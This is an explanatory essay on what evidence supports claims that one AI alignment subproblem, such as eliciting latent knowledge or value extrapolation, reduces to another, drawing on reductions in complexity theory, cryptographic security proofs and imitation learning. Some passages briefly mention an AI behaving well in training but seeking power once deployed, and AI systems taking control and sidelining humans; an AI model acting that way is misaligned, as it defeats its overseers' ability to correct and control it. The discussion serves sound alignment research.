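# Standards of evidence for claims that one AI alignment problem reduces to another

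## What does it mean to say that one alignment problem reduces to another?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to behave in line with human intentions or values. The problem arises because developers choose a measure of success and a training process adjusts the system until it scores well, instead of anyone writing out the system's behaviour by hand. The developers may have chosen a poor measure, or the system may have learned to score well in a way that goes wrong outside training. Making the system more intelligent would not solve the problem, because, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an introductory survey, points out, a system could understand what people want without caring about it.

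Researchers rarely work on this problem as a whole. The same survey divides it into subproblems such as specification (whether the developers told the system the right thing to do) and generalization (whether the system keeps doing it in situations unlike its training). *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) sets out two other divisions, which Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah had discussed in 2018. In one, developers first get a system that is trying to do what they want, and then make it competent enough to succeed. In the other, they first define an objective that captures what they want, and then optimize for it.

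Researchers have claimed that solving one part of alignment would solve, or very nearly solve, the whole problem. They have said this about several different parts, often in a sentence or two. We need to know what such a claim means before we can ask what evidence would support it.

### The claim and its direction

A reduction claim has the form "A reduces to B", meaning that a solution to problem B would yield a solution to problem A. A is the original problem, which people ultimately want solved, and B is the core problem, whose solution is supposed to be enough. The remaining problems are whatever else someone must solve or assume to get from a solution to B to a solution to A. The term "reduction" comes from computer science, where it has an exact meaning.

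A reduces to B if every solution to B can be turned into a solution to A. B can be much harder than A, even though "reduces to" suggests shrinking in ordinary English. In *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), Alex Turner, of the research centre CHAI, criticised a popular division of alignment for making the problem harder. It divides alignment into outer alignment (choosing a training objective whose pursuit would be good) and inner alignment (getting the trained system to pursue that objective). The strategy behind the division is to capture what people want in the objective to a very high degree, train on it, and get the AI to care about nothing else. Turner thinks each step introduces a serious difficulty or an assumption that is unnecessary. If he is right but the strategy would still work, then alignment does reduce to those steps,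 but the reduction is of no use to anyone with an easier route.

An argument that A can't be solved without solving B shows that B reduces to A, because any solution to A would then yield a solution to B. Such arguments are often easier to make, and a reader can mistake a good one for evidence that solving B is enough to solve A.

### Four claims that sound alike

So there are at least four things somebody might mean by saying that B is the key to A:

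1. B is necessary for A: nobody can solve A without solving B.
2. B is sufficient for A: a solution to B is enough, with nothing added.
3. B is sufficient for A given further assumptions: a solution to B is not enough by itself, but it is enough if certain other things hold.
4. B is the hardest part of A: more of the difficulty lies there than anywhere else.

Only the two sufficiency claims are reduction claims. The stronger one, that solving one problem is enough to solve the other with nothing added, is hard to believe for a problem as large as alignment.

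An everyday example shows how the four differ. A father has promised that there will be a cake on the table at four o'clock for his daughter's birthday. Making room on the table is necessary and takes a minute, but it isn't sufficient. Having her grandmother come round at half past three and put a cake on the table is sufficient by itself. It isn't necessary, because he could get a cake another way, and arranging it takes only a phone call. A good recipe is sufficient only if he also has a working oven, the ingredients, a free afternoon and the ability to follow instructions. It isn't necessary, because he could buy a cake, and finding a recipe is easy. Now suppose his daughter would like a stegosaurus in green icing and he decides to make it himself. The icing is then the hardest part of the afternoon, but it isn't necessary, because a plain cake would keep the promise. Nor is it sufficient,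 even with the oven and the ingredients, if he has no recipe for the cake underneath.

The icing is the hardest part only of the plan he chose, and a different plan would have a different hardest part. The icing also becomes sufficient once one assumes that the rest of the cake is already made. Since anything is sufficient for anything under generous enough assumptions, a claim of sufficiency given assumptions has no definite content until somebody states them, and it is worth little if they contain most of the original problem.

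Published statements about alignment blur these meanings. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) as "central to alignment". ELK is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, including what its human overseers cannot see. Calling ELK "central" does not literally assert any of the four claims. The closest is that ELK is the hardest part of alignment, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls it a good candidate for the subproblem that hides the "real meat" of alignment.

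The same report also makes a claim of sufficiency given assumptions. It says that a solution to ELK may be enough for outer alignment if other techniques, which it describes as still rough, can be made to work with it. The original problem in that claim is outer alignment, not alignment as a whole. The report adds that its plan, even if carried out perfectly, could still produce a system that behaves well in training and seeks power once deployed.

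Christiano and colleagues also come close to claiming necessity when they write that people will somehow have to deal with or avoid the risk that powerful AIs know crucial facts they do not report. This is a much weaker requirement than solving ELK in the demanding form they set themselves. They describe two ways in which optimists hope to manage without such a solution: ELK might turn out to be easy in practice, or weaker AIs that people can oversee by other means might help them reach a safer position first. Describing ELK only as "central" omits both the weaker requirement and these two possibilities.

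Stuart Armstrong made several of the claims at once when he and his co-founders launched a company, Aligned AI, in 2022. In *We're Aligned AI AMA*, he repeated the company's view that solving value extrapolation, the problem of carrying values over from one context to another, is "necessary and almost sufficient for alignment", and that it is the bottleneck of AI safety research. The claim of necessity is clear, and "bottleneck" is at least close to a claim about the hardest part. "Almost sufficient" is less clear, because it implies that something else is needed but doesn't specify what. The most charitable reading is that a solution would be sufficient given certain assumptions, which Armstrong doesn't list.

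John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* lists two assumptions under which inner alignment would reduce to interpretability. The first is that the AI contains a search process whose target can be changed, and the second is that its internal concepts line up with human ones (the natural abstraction hypothesis). Developers with very good tools for reading what goes on inside a trained system could then find the process the AI uses to search for plans, and point it at the AI's own internal concept of whatever they want it to pursue. Wentworth called this "a true reduction of the problem" and complained that other proposals only shuffle the hard part from one black box to another. He says his plan leaves outer alignment unsolved.

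Because Wentworth had named the assumptions, readers could challenge them directly. One thought that the AI systems people will care about probably won't contain the right kind of search process. Another argued that efficient systems rely on shortcuts specialized to a single goal. For example, a chess engine's stored endgames are useless for any goal other than winning. Evidence could settle this disagreement, whereas the word "almost" would have given readers nothing specific to dispute.

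### What counts as solved

All four claims depend on what it means to solve a problem, and that meaning can shift for either the original problem or the core problem. In Armstrong's claim, the core problem is value extrapolation. A reader of his founding post, *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, asked how anyone would know that it had been solved. The reader guessed that it is solved when the trained system's outputs in deployment lead to good outcomes by human standards. If so, the core problem is the original problem under another name, and the reduction is true but unhelpful.

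Armstrong replied that one would examine the algorithm's internals and prove theorems about it, rather than look only at its behaviour. He compared the situation to NASA's in 1968, when it had solved many of the problems on the way to a moon landing and had a plan for putting the solutions together. He also listed signs of success, including good results wherever full testing is possible, theoretical models of extreme situations, and failed attempts to break the approach. The reader answered, rightly it seems, that alignment researchers were mostly looking for these signs anyway. The list reasonably describes how confidence in a solution would grow, but it would apply to almost any approach to alignment, and it doesn't specify what a solution to value extrapolation would be.

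The difficulty remains even when terms are carefully defined. In *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), Evan Hubinger drew a diagram of implications in which solving a problem's direct subproblems is sufficient to solve the problem, "though not necessarily vice versa". One implication is that intent alignment and capability robustness together give impact alignment. Roughly, a system that has good aims, and pursues them well even in unfamiliar conditions, takes no actions that people would judge bad or dangerous. A commenter tested this with the case of a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous AI and so causes a catastrophe. If the implication holds, the researcher must lack capability robustness, but the commenter could not say in what sense. Whether the implication holds depends on how much "pursues them well" covers. If the phrase includes never making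 a catastrophic mistake, the implication holds, but much of the original problem is now part of the definition.

The original problem is alignment itself, so we need to know what it would take to solve it. Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) starts from two goals. The first, Safety, is avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their designers nor their users intended, until those systems are the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. The second, Benefits, is gaining access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, meaning AI vastly better than human experts at almost any cognitive task. Carlsmith thinks the core difficulty is that pursuing Benefits can lead to failure on Safety.

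For Carlsmith, people fail on alignment if they fail on Safety. They solve it if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent AI agents, and become able to safely use those agents' main beneficial capabilities. Between failing and solving, people can avoid the problem by never building such agents. They can also handle it by building the agents and keeping control, but being able to use them safely only for certain tasks, such as mathematical research, or only in very restrictive environments.

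Whether a reduction claim is true can depend on whether alignment must be solved or only handled, in Carlsmith's sense. One example is the claim that alignment reduces to confinement, the problem of keeping a superintelligent agent inside a secure environment. A solution to confinement could well be enough to handle alignment, but it would not be enough to solve it if the agent's most valuable work has to happen outside that environment.

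Claims of necessity depend just as much on the standard chosen for alignment. Carlsmith describes five standards more exacting than his own and requires none of them: scaling safely to the most powerful AI agents possible, doing so while keeping pace with extremely incautious competitors, never losing control at any later date, not losing control in the first few decades, and "complete alignment", in which AIs fully share the values that people would endorse in the limit of reflection. Getting an AI's values exactly right is necessary by definition for complete alignment, but it isn't necessary on Carlsmith's standard. In earlier notes under the same title, he allowed that developers might solve the problem by controlling their superintelligences and getting good work out of them, even if the systems never shared human values. Two people can therefore agree about every fact concerning AI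 and still disagree about whether alignment requires solving the problem of human values.

Carlsmith says that a solution in his sense is not "enough on its own", especially where competition continues. He sets the stricter standards aside partly because people who had met his standard would have safe, superintelligent help with the rest. This reasoning itself has the form of a reduction claim, in which the core problem is getting safe superintelligent help and the original problem is safety at larger scales. It holds only if the helpers can do the job, which Carlsmith does not take for granted. They might report that they can find no safe way to scale further, though he remarks that humans working alone would not have done better in that case.

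A more radical objection is that no standard of "solved" is adequate. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment is neither a property one can verify in a model nor a problem one can solve in training. Human objectives are hard to specify, and AI systems act in a society that keeps changing. Even with a fixed environment and a concrete target, there may be no general guarantee that a complex system will meet the target in every condition it encounters, and at large scale rare failures add up. This is a strong objection to the claim that alignment reduces, once and for all, to some technical problem. It is much weaker against claims about a narrower original problem, such as Wentworth's claim about inner alignment. Part of the objection also doesn't apply to Carlsmith's standard, because he doesn't require a solution to be permanent.

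### What hangs on these claims

Researchers use such claims to decide what to work on and to persuade others to join them. Armstrong helped found a company based on his claim. One of his reasons was that progress on a central problem is progress on alignment in general, so a single error would not make all the work useless. ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposed strategies for ELK. In one round, it evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded eight of those people a total of $70,000. On the forum where ARC announced its report, one later reviewer said they entered the contest shortly after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety. Another ranked the announcement among the most important posts of 2021 for the growth of the field, and noted that ELK was still an open problem as far as they knew.

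The four claims have different implications for a funder. If B is necessary, someone must eventually fund work on it, but that is no reason to stop funding other work. Only a claim of sufficiency could justify dropping the alternatives, and if the sufficiency depends on assumptions, work on those assumptions needs funding too. If B is the hardest part, it may make sense to start there, knowing that a solution might leave a good deal undone. Christiano and colleagues gave roughly this last kind of advice. They recommended starting with ELK, although they observed that many directions in theoretical alignment research, such as work on the complexity of human values and on decision theory, do not seem relevant to it. They expected some of those other problems to turn up along the way.

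## What does a reduction establish in complexity theory and cryptography?

In computer science, a reduction is an algorithm and a proof that it works. Complexity theorists, who study how much computation problems require, use reductions to compare problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Cryptographers use them to argue that breaking a system would be about as hard as solving a well-known mathematical problem. People may trust reduction claims about alignment somewhat more because of these proofs, so it matters what the proofs contain.

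### Translating one problem into another

In complexity theory, a problem is a whole family of questions, and each question is an instance of it. An instance of the problem 3-SAT is a logical formula made of clauses, with three conditions in each clause. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Here is an instance with three clauses:

(x or y or z) and (not-x or y or not-z) and (not-x or not-y or z)

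An instance of the independent set problem is a set of points, lines between some pairs of them, and a number k. The question is whether one can choose k points with no line between any two. For example, a host has this problem if he wants to invite k people from a list where some pairs refuse to be in the same room.

3-SAT reduces to independent set. To translate the formula, we draw one point for each condition in each clause, which makes nine points. We draw lines between all three points of the same clause, and between any two points that contradict each other, such as the x in the first clause and the not-x in the second. We set k to the number of clauses, which is three. One choice of three points with no lines between them is y from the first clause, y from the second and not-x from the third. If y is true and x is false, every clause is true, whatever z is.

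This works for every formula. Suppose some choice of values makes the formula true. Each clause then contains at least one true condition. If we pick one from each clause, the k points we picked have no lines between them, because points from different clauses are joined only if they contradict each other, and two true conditions can't. Conversely, suppose there are k points with no lines between them. No two can come from the same clause, so there is exactly one in each. None of them contradict each other, so some choice of values makes them all true, which makes the formula true.

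This is a many-one reduction, which turns each instance of the original problem into one instance of the core problem with the same answer. The work is easy to bound because it grows roughly with the square of the number of clauses. A formula with 100 clauses gives 300 points and 44,850 pairs of points to check. The proof holds even for formulas that an adversary has chosen to cause trouble, and translating a formula doesn't require understanding it.

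Other reductions call a solver repeatedly. Suppose a 3-SAT solver returns only "yes" or "no", and we want values of the variables that satisfy the formula above. We first ask whether the formula has a solution. The answer is yes, so we set x to true and ask again. If the answer is still yes, we keep that value, and otherwise we set x to false. We then do the same for y and z. Four calls are enough for three variables, and here all three variables end up true. This procedure is adaptive because each question depends on earlier answers. In a non-adaptive reduction, we could write down all the questions before getting any answers.

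A reduction can be valid even when nobody knows a fast algorithm for either problem. 3-SAT and independent set both belong to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly. They are also NP-complete, meaning that every problem in NP reduces to them. Yet Ilango and Lombardi (2025) point out in *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity* that the best known algorithm for a generic problem in NP still amounts to trying every candidate solution. The reductions show that a fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them, but they provide no such algorithm and no evidence that one exists.

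### From most cases to every case

The translation from 3-SAT relies on a solver that is right about every network. A solver that is wrong about one network in a hundred might fail on every network that comes from a formula, since those networks are unusual. A worst-case to average-case reduction avoids this problem by turning a solver that works on enough random instances into one that works on every instance.

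The discrete logarithm is the simplest example. With the prime 23 and the base 5, every number from 1 to 22 is the remainder that some power of 5 leaves when divided by 23, and the exponent of that power is the number's discrete logarithm. For example, 5⁶ is 15,625, which leaves remainder 8, so the discrete logarithm of 8 is 6. Computing the remainder from the exponent is easy even for enormous primes, but nobody knows a fast way to compute the exponent from the remainder on an ordinary computer.

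Suppose a solver fails on 8. Choose an exponent at random, say 3. The remainder of 5³ is 10, and 8 times 10 is 80, which leaves remainder 11. Ask the solver for the logarithm of 11 and suppose it correctly returns 9. Multiplying by 5³ added 3 to the exponent, so subtract 3 to get 6, which is the logarithm of 8. (If the subtraction gives a negative number, add 22.)

If the random exponent is equally likely to be any of the 22 possibilities, the number passed to the solver is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 22, even though we started with 8. For a large prime, a solver that works on 10% of numbers therefore has a 10% chance of success on each try, so solving any instance takes ten tries on average. After 44 tries, the chance of never having succeeded is below 1%. We can detect wrong answers by raising the base to the power the solver returns.

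Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), gives the discrete logarithm as an example of a random self-reducible problem, meaning one where solving random instances is enough to solve any instance. For a fixed prime and base, the discrete logarithm therefore can't be hard for a few numbers and easy for the rest. But the argument doesn't carry over from one prime to another, so the problem could still be easy for some primes.

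Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005), in *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, give a general definition. The reduction must solve the original problem on every input when given access to any solver that is right on all but a small fraction of random inputs to the core problem. This must hold even if an adversary chose the solver's mistakes to do the most damage. The mistakes usually have to be much rarer than in the discrete logarithm example, because a "no" often can't be checked. Suppose the reduction queries the solver on ten random inputs and the solver is wrong on one input in forty. The chance that all ten answers are right is then at least three quarters, and repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer makes the chance of error as small as desired.

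Cryptographers want such reductions because people generate keys at random, so a problem with some hard instances is no use to them if the random ones are easy. Their best-known successes concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In 1996, as Bogdanov and Trevisan recount, Miklós Ajtai showed that an algorithm for finding the shortest vector in lattices from a certain random distribution could be used to find an approximately shortest vector in every lattice.

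In 2005, Oded Regev proved a similar theorem for learning with errors, a problem about linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. One version of the problem is to tell such equations from random ones. According to *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2019), the theorem shows that a solver for average instances would give a quantum algorithm that works on any lattice. The algorithm would find a set of vectors that generates the lattice and whose longest vector is within a certain factor of the shortest possible.

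The value of these theorems depends on how hard the original problem is, since a guarantee of being as hard as its worst case isn't much reassurance if that worst case turns out to be manageable. In Ajtai's case, Bogdanov and Trevisan note that the approximate problem is unlikely to be NP-complete, because "no" answers also have short proofs. In Regev's case, according to Koblitz and Menezes, researchers know that the lattice problem is hard for approximation factors much smaller than the relevant ones and easy for much larger ones, but nobody has seriously studied the range in between.

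It would be better still to start from an NP-complete problem, but Bogdanov and Trevisan show that a non-adaptive reduction from such a problem to the average case of a problem in NP would collapse the polynomial hierarchy to its third level. The hierarchy is an infinite sequence of classes of apparently harder and harder problems, and most complexity theorists don't expect it to collapse. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against non-adaptive reductions of this kind, though it doesn't prove them impossible.

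The idea of the proof goes back to Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow in 1993. Suppose 3-SAT had such a reduction. Then a powerful but possibly dishonest prover could convince a sceptic that a formula has no solution, which is surprising because there is usually no short way to show this. The sceptic prepares many runs of the reduction and sends the prover the questions from all of them in one batch. The prover must attach a proof to every "yes", so it can lie only by answering "no" when the true answer is "yes". But the sceptic has been told roughly what share of the answers should be "yes", and rejects the batch if there are too few.

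This leaves the prover little room to cheat. If each run asks 10 questions and there are a million runs, the prover can tell about 10,000 lies undetected, which spoil at most one run in a hundred. The other runs give the right verdict. Feigenbaum and Fortnow needed the questions to have the same random distribution for every formula. Bogdanov and Trevisan removed that condition but still needed the questions to be non-adaptive, so that the sceptic could send them in one batch. The lattice reductions are adaptive, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

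Another approach is to add the assumption that indistinguishability obfuscation exists, as Ilango and Lombardi do. This kind of obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled one came from. Earlier work had shown that if obfuscation exists and satisfiability is hard in the worst case, then one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse on average. Ilango and Lombardi remark that this argument seems circular, because every known construction of obfuscation assumes that some problems in NP are hard on average. Their own theorem yields more than it assumes, because it starts from moderately strong obfuscation and the assumption that satisfiability takes nearly brute-force time in the worst case, and derives functions that take nearly brute-force time to reverse.

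### The parts of a security proof

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, says that cryptographic practice should rest on a clear definition of one's goals, a clear definition of one's assumptions, and a rigorous argument that the system meets the goals if the assumptions hold. Damgård, in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, illustrates all three with the example of a protocol for exchanging confidential messages with RSA encryption. RSA turns a message into a number, raises it to a public power, and keeps the remainder on division by a large public number.

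The definition of security describes what an attacker can do and what counts as success. For instance, the attacker might be allowed to see the decryption of any message except a target message, and succeed by decrypting the target. The proof covers only attacks that the definition allows, so if the definition doesn't let the attacker measure radiation from the equipment or time how long a device takes to reject a message, the proof doesn't rule out attacks that use those measurements.

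The assumption is that nobody can feasibly recover a number from its RSA encryption. The reduction is an algorithm that recovers such numbers by using any successful attacker on the protocol as a subroutine, so breaking the assumption reduces to breaking the protocol. The designer can conclude that the protocol is secure if the assumption holds, because a successful attacker would yield a way to break RSA. For the designer, the original problem is to build a secure protocol, and the core problem is to find a computation that is hard. The reduction shows that a solution to the core problem provides a solution to the original one.

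Koblitz and Menezes count an exact description of the protocol as a further component. They also want a final step where people tell practitioners only what the theorem guarantees. Each component can fail separately, and some published proofs have been wrong. Even a correct proof leaves the assumption unproved, because nobody can currently prove that problems of this kind are hard.

Cryptographers reduce a protocol's security to simpler assumptions, instead of just assuming that the protocol is secure, because simpler assumptions are easier to evaluate, according to Goldreich. His example is zero-knowledge proofs, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. When researchers first defined these proofs, they wondered whether any hard problem had them, and Goldreich thinks an uninformed person would still guess that none does. But a theorem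 shows that some hard problems have zero-knowledge proofs if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most people find it easy to believe that such functions exist, so the reduction gives them a reason to believe a claim that would otherwise seem doubtful. Goldreich says the reduction is the only argument we have for that claim.

### How much a reduction loses

Damgård describes loss in terms of time. Suppose an attacker who breaks the system in time T would let us solve the hard problem in time f(T). The reduction is tight if f(T) is about the same as T. If f(T) is T², the reduction is much weaker, because assuming that the hard problem takes at least 2¹²⁸ steps then guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁶⁴ steps.

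Koblitz and Menezes also take the chance of success into account. If the attacker takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction solves the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′, then the loss, which they call the tightness gap, is (T′ε)/(Tε′). For example, a reduction might have to guess in advance which of 2⁴⁰ messages the attacker will forge. Even if it takes no longer than the attacker, it succeeds only about once for every 2⁴⁰ times the attacker succeeds, so the loss is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion.

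A problem has 128 bits of security if solving it takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. If a scheme relies on the assumption that a problem has 128 bits of security, and the reduction loses a factor of 2⁴⁰, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes 2¹²⁸/2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ operations, or 88 bits. To guarantee 128 bits, the designer would need a problem with 168 bits. Losses multiply along a chain of reductions, so two reductions that each lose a factor of 2⁴⁰ lose 2⁸⁰ in total, and the same 128-bit assumption guarantees only 48 bits.

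Actual losses can be far larger. For one reasonable choice of parameters, Koblitz and Menezes report a loss of 2⁵⁰⁴ in Regev's theorem, based on a calculation they made with two colleagues. A guarantee that an attack takes at least 2⁻⁵⁰⁴ times as long as solving a hard problem is useless at any key size people would use. Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017) complain in *Another look at tightness II* that leading researchers often fail to take such losses seriously. In *Verifying Solutions to LWE with Implications for Concrete Security*, Sarkar and Singha (2019) later worked out how one step of Regev's argument, a statistical test for checking possible solutions, affects the size of the loss.

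Many theorems only describe what happens as keys grow without limit, and people can mistake them for guarantees about a particular key size. For example, the Blum-Blum-Shub generator produces random-looking bits by repeated squaring, and a theorem of this kind gives roughly the number of bits that can safely be taken from each squaring. Some readers took it to mean that nine bits were safe with a 768-bit modulus. Koblitz and Menezes put that size into a concrete version of the theorem and found that it guaranteed security only against attackers with a negative running time, so it gave no assurance against any real attacker.

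A loss in the proof needn't mean that the system is weak. Koblitz and Menezes list four possibilities. Somebody may find a tighter proof, perhaps after a small change to the system. A tight proof may need a stronger assumption. There may be no tight proof, but a convincing informal argument that the loss doesn't matter in practice. Or the loss may reflect a real weakness, with an attack that works against anyone who picked key sizes as though the proof were tight. They call this last possibility a "nightmare scenario" and think nobody should dismiss a large loss without first ruling that scenario out.

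A loose proof sometimes does correspond to a real weakness. *Another Look at Tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2011) studied message authentication codes, tags that let a recipient check who sent a message. The natural proof that a code stays secure when many people use it loses a factor equal to the number of users. An attacker who will settle for anybody's key can check each guess against every user at once, so an attack can go faster by that same factor. With a million users, this removes about 20 bits of security. Koblitz and Menezes describe another case, in which the designers of the MQDSS signature scheme had a loose proof and chose key sizes for 128 bits of security. In 2019, two researchers showed how to forge a signature in 2⁹⁵ operations. Their attack didn't contradict the proof, which didn't guarantee security at any particular key size.

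Koblitz and Menezes (2004) began the dispute over such proofs in *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, where they argued that the mathematical style of theorem and proof has limited relevance to cryptography. Goldreich called their claims "utterly wrong". He thinks rigour is indispensable in cryptography because a designer's intuitions are about the situations he imagined, and attackers look for others.

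Damgård replies more specifically that even a loose reduction rules out some kinds of failure. His example is PKCS#1, an old standard for encrypting with RSA. Daniel Bleichenbacher broke it by exploiting a flaw in the protocol's design, without solving the RSA problem. If there had been even a loose reduction from RSA to breaking PKCS#1, any efficient attack on PKCS#1 would have given an efficient way to break RSA, so an attack like Bleichenbacher's, which gave no help with breaking RSA, could not have existed. Damgård accepts that a loose reduction doesn't help anyone choose key sizes, but he says it does show that the design has no shortcuts around the hard problem. In his experience, design errors are usually such shortcuts.

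Koblitz and Menezes seem to be right that a loose proof may guarantee nothing at the key sizes people use. Damgård also seems to be right that such a proof excludes attacks that stay feasible however large the keys become, such as Bleichenbacher's. Koblitz and Menezes even agree that proofs can rule out certain kinds of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest. The two sides disagree about how much confidence a loose proof should give people in a system. The answer depends on whether they fear a flaw in the design or an attack that is faster than they expected.

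### Assumptions that somebody could refute

Naor begins with a story about two cryptographers, Alice and Bob. Alice has designed a signature scheme with very short signatures, and Bob asks what assumption it is based on. She replies that it is based on a new function for scrambling messages and the assumption that someone who has seen many signatures still can't produce another one. Bob should wonder whether this is any weaker than assuming that the scheme is secure. A reduction from such an assumption would be valid but would give almost no additional reason to believe the scheme is secure.

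Naor proposes classifying assumptions by how hard it would be to disprove them. He imagines a challenge that anyone can try to solve. If the assumption is false, someone should be able to solve the challenge with high probability, and any solution should show that the assumption is false. An assumption is falsifiable in this sense if it has such a challenge and solutions can be checked efficiently. The challenge should also be short, and ideally anyone could check a solution without secret information.

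Factoring shows why such a challenge can be hard to design. Suppose the assumption is that no feasible algorithm can factor more than one in a million products of two large primes. Publishing a single random product would be a poor test, because someone who can factor two in a million would disprove the assumption but almost certainly fail the challenge. The challenger should therefore let people choose among roughly a million products, but listing them all would make the challenge enormous. Naor instead publishes a short mathematical rule that defines a large set of numbers, and anyone who factors a suitable number from the set wins.

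He calls assumptions like this one "efficiently falsifiable", because a short challenge is enough even when the assumption allows an attacker only a tiny chance of success. The RSA assumption is in a weaker class, which he calls "falsifiable", because nobody knows a similar short rule for RSA and the challenger has to publish the whole list. For a third class, "somewhat falsifiable" assumptions, the only known test may be to run the supposed attacker's program and see whether it works.

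Some assumptions, such as knowledge of exponent, don't seem to fit any of the three classes. Suppose someone is given two numbers, g and h, and must raise both to the same secret power. The assumption is that the only feasible way to do this is to choose the power first, so whoever succeeds must know it. More exactly, for every program that produces such pairs, there is another program that produces the same pairs along with the power. To refute this, someone would have to present a program and show that no other program extracts the power from it, and it isn't clear how anyone could check that. The assumption that one can always extract what an AI model knows, which matters for ELK, has much the same form and may be hard to refute for the same reason.

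Naor suggests that a security proof is interesting if the system's security seems hard to test but the proof bases it on an assumption that is easy to test. The same standard would suit alignment. It is hard to test directly whether a very capable AI system would be safe, so a reduction to something researchers could easily test would be valuable even if it weakened the guarantee considerably. A reduction to another property that nobody can test would be much less useful.

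### How alignment claims compare

The claims by Armstrong, Wentworth, and Christiano and colleagues are a small sample, and a few results about AI systems are theorems. But these informal claims are fairly typical in what they include and leave out. They are strongest at naming the two problems and weakest where a number is needed. It would be unreasonable to expect a full proof from an early research proposal, but several of the missing features don't require one.

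| Feature of a formal reduction | Do informal alignment claims have it? |
|---|---|
| It names an original problem and a core problem | Usually. Wentworth names inner alignment and interpretability. |
| It defines both problems exactly | Rarely. Armstrong doesn't define a solution to value extrapolation. |
| It gives a procedure for turning a solution to the core problem into a solution to the original one | Sometimes, in outline, as Wentworth does. |
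| It bounds the cost of that procedure | Almost never. |
| It proves that the procedure works in every case the claim covers | Almost never. The argument is usually informal, and often no one has said which cases it covers. |
| It states its assumptions | Sometimes. Wentworth states two, and Armstrong states none. |
| Its assumptions come with an efficiently checkable test | Rarely. Wentworth sets no test that would settle whether his assumptions hold. |
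| It states how much of the guarantee it loses | Almost never. Christiano and colleagues don't say how reliable outer alignment would be if the solution to ELK were imperfect. |

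## What must an alignment reduction state before anyone can test it?

Nobody can test a reduction claim without knowing what would make it false. People who make informal claims about alignment rarely specify this, but they often could by adding a few sentences, without a proof. They would write an explicit conditional: if somebody solves the core problem to a given standard, and certain assumptions hold, then a given procedure solves the original problem to a given standard.

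Machine learning has an example of a reduction with every part specified. It is closer to alignment than 3-SAT is, because it concerns a system that learns from people and sometimes makes mistakes.

### Copying an expert driver

In imitation learning, a program learns a task by copying an expert. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) used the racing game Super Tux Kart as one of their tests. The program had to learn to drive from screen images and a human player's actions.

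The usual approach treats driving as a prediction problem. A person drives, the program records each image and what the person did, and a standard algorithm learns to predict the action from the image. The original problem is to drive well and the core problem is to predict well. Good algorithms for prediction already exist, so the reduction is attractive. But it isn't obvious how well a program that predicts well will drive.

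Suppose a run lasts T steps and each step has a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means that nothing went wrong. Suppose also that the program predicts the wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert gets into. Ross and Bagnell showed that these mistakes can add on the order of T²ε to the total loss of a run, even though the program would make only about Tε mistakes along the expert's route. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, T²ε is 10 and Tε is 0.1.

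Mistakes compound because the program's steering determines what it sees next. The expert stays near the middle of the road, so the recordings contain few images of a car with two wheels on the grass. The program's error rate of one in a thousand covers only the situations the expert got into, so it may not hold once the program drifts onto the grass. The program may then steer wrongly on every remaining step.

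An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps is 0.1 mistakes per run. In the worst case, they all fall on the first step, so one run in ten starts with a mistake that can spoil all 100 steps, for an average of 10 spoiled steps per run. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the run, the average is about 5, because a typical mistake has only half the run left to spoil. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. Their formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes with these numbers, so the compounding is real and not just the result of a pessimistic bound.

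The same paper introduced an interactive method called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The program first trains on the expert's driving. Then it drives, and the expert says what he would have done in each situation it gets into. The program adds these answers to its data, retrains on all of it, and drives again, for many rounds. The data soon include many situations where the car is on the grass, with the expert's advice on how to get back.

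How much this helps depends on how easily the expert could recover from a mistake. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. Ross and colleagues proved that if the program's error rate is ε in the situations its own driving leads to, its mistakes add at most uTε to the total cost.

We can see why by letting the program drive first and then hand the wheel to the expert. Each one-step delay in the handover gives the program one more decision. On average over the run, that decision is wrong with probability ε, and a wrong decision adds at most u to the total loss. After T delays the program drives the whole way, so the total extra loss is at most uTε. If u is 1, this is 0.1 in our example. If the road runs along a cliff, so that one wrong turn ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as 100 and the bound is 10 again.

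The better guarantee requires the expert to be available throughout training, and an error rate of 0.001 may be harder to achieve when the program also faces situations caused by its own mistakes. The theorem about DAgger also requires a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited data in each round, and it adds a constant to uTε. So a program with an error rate of 0.001 would achieve 0.1, but DAgger is not guaranteed to achieve 0.1 after a particular number of rounds.

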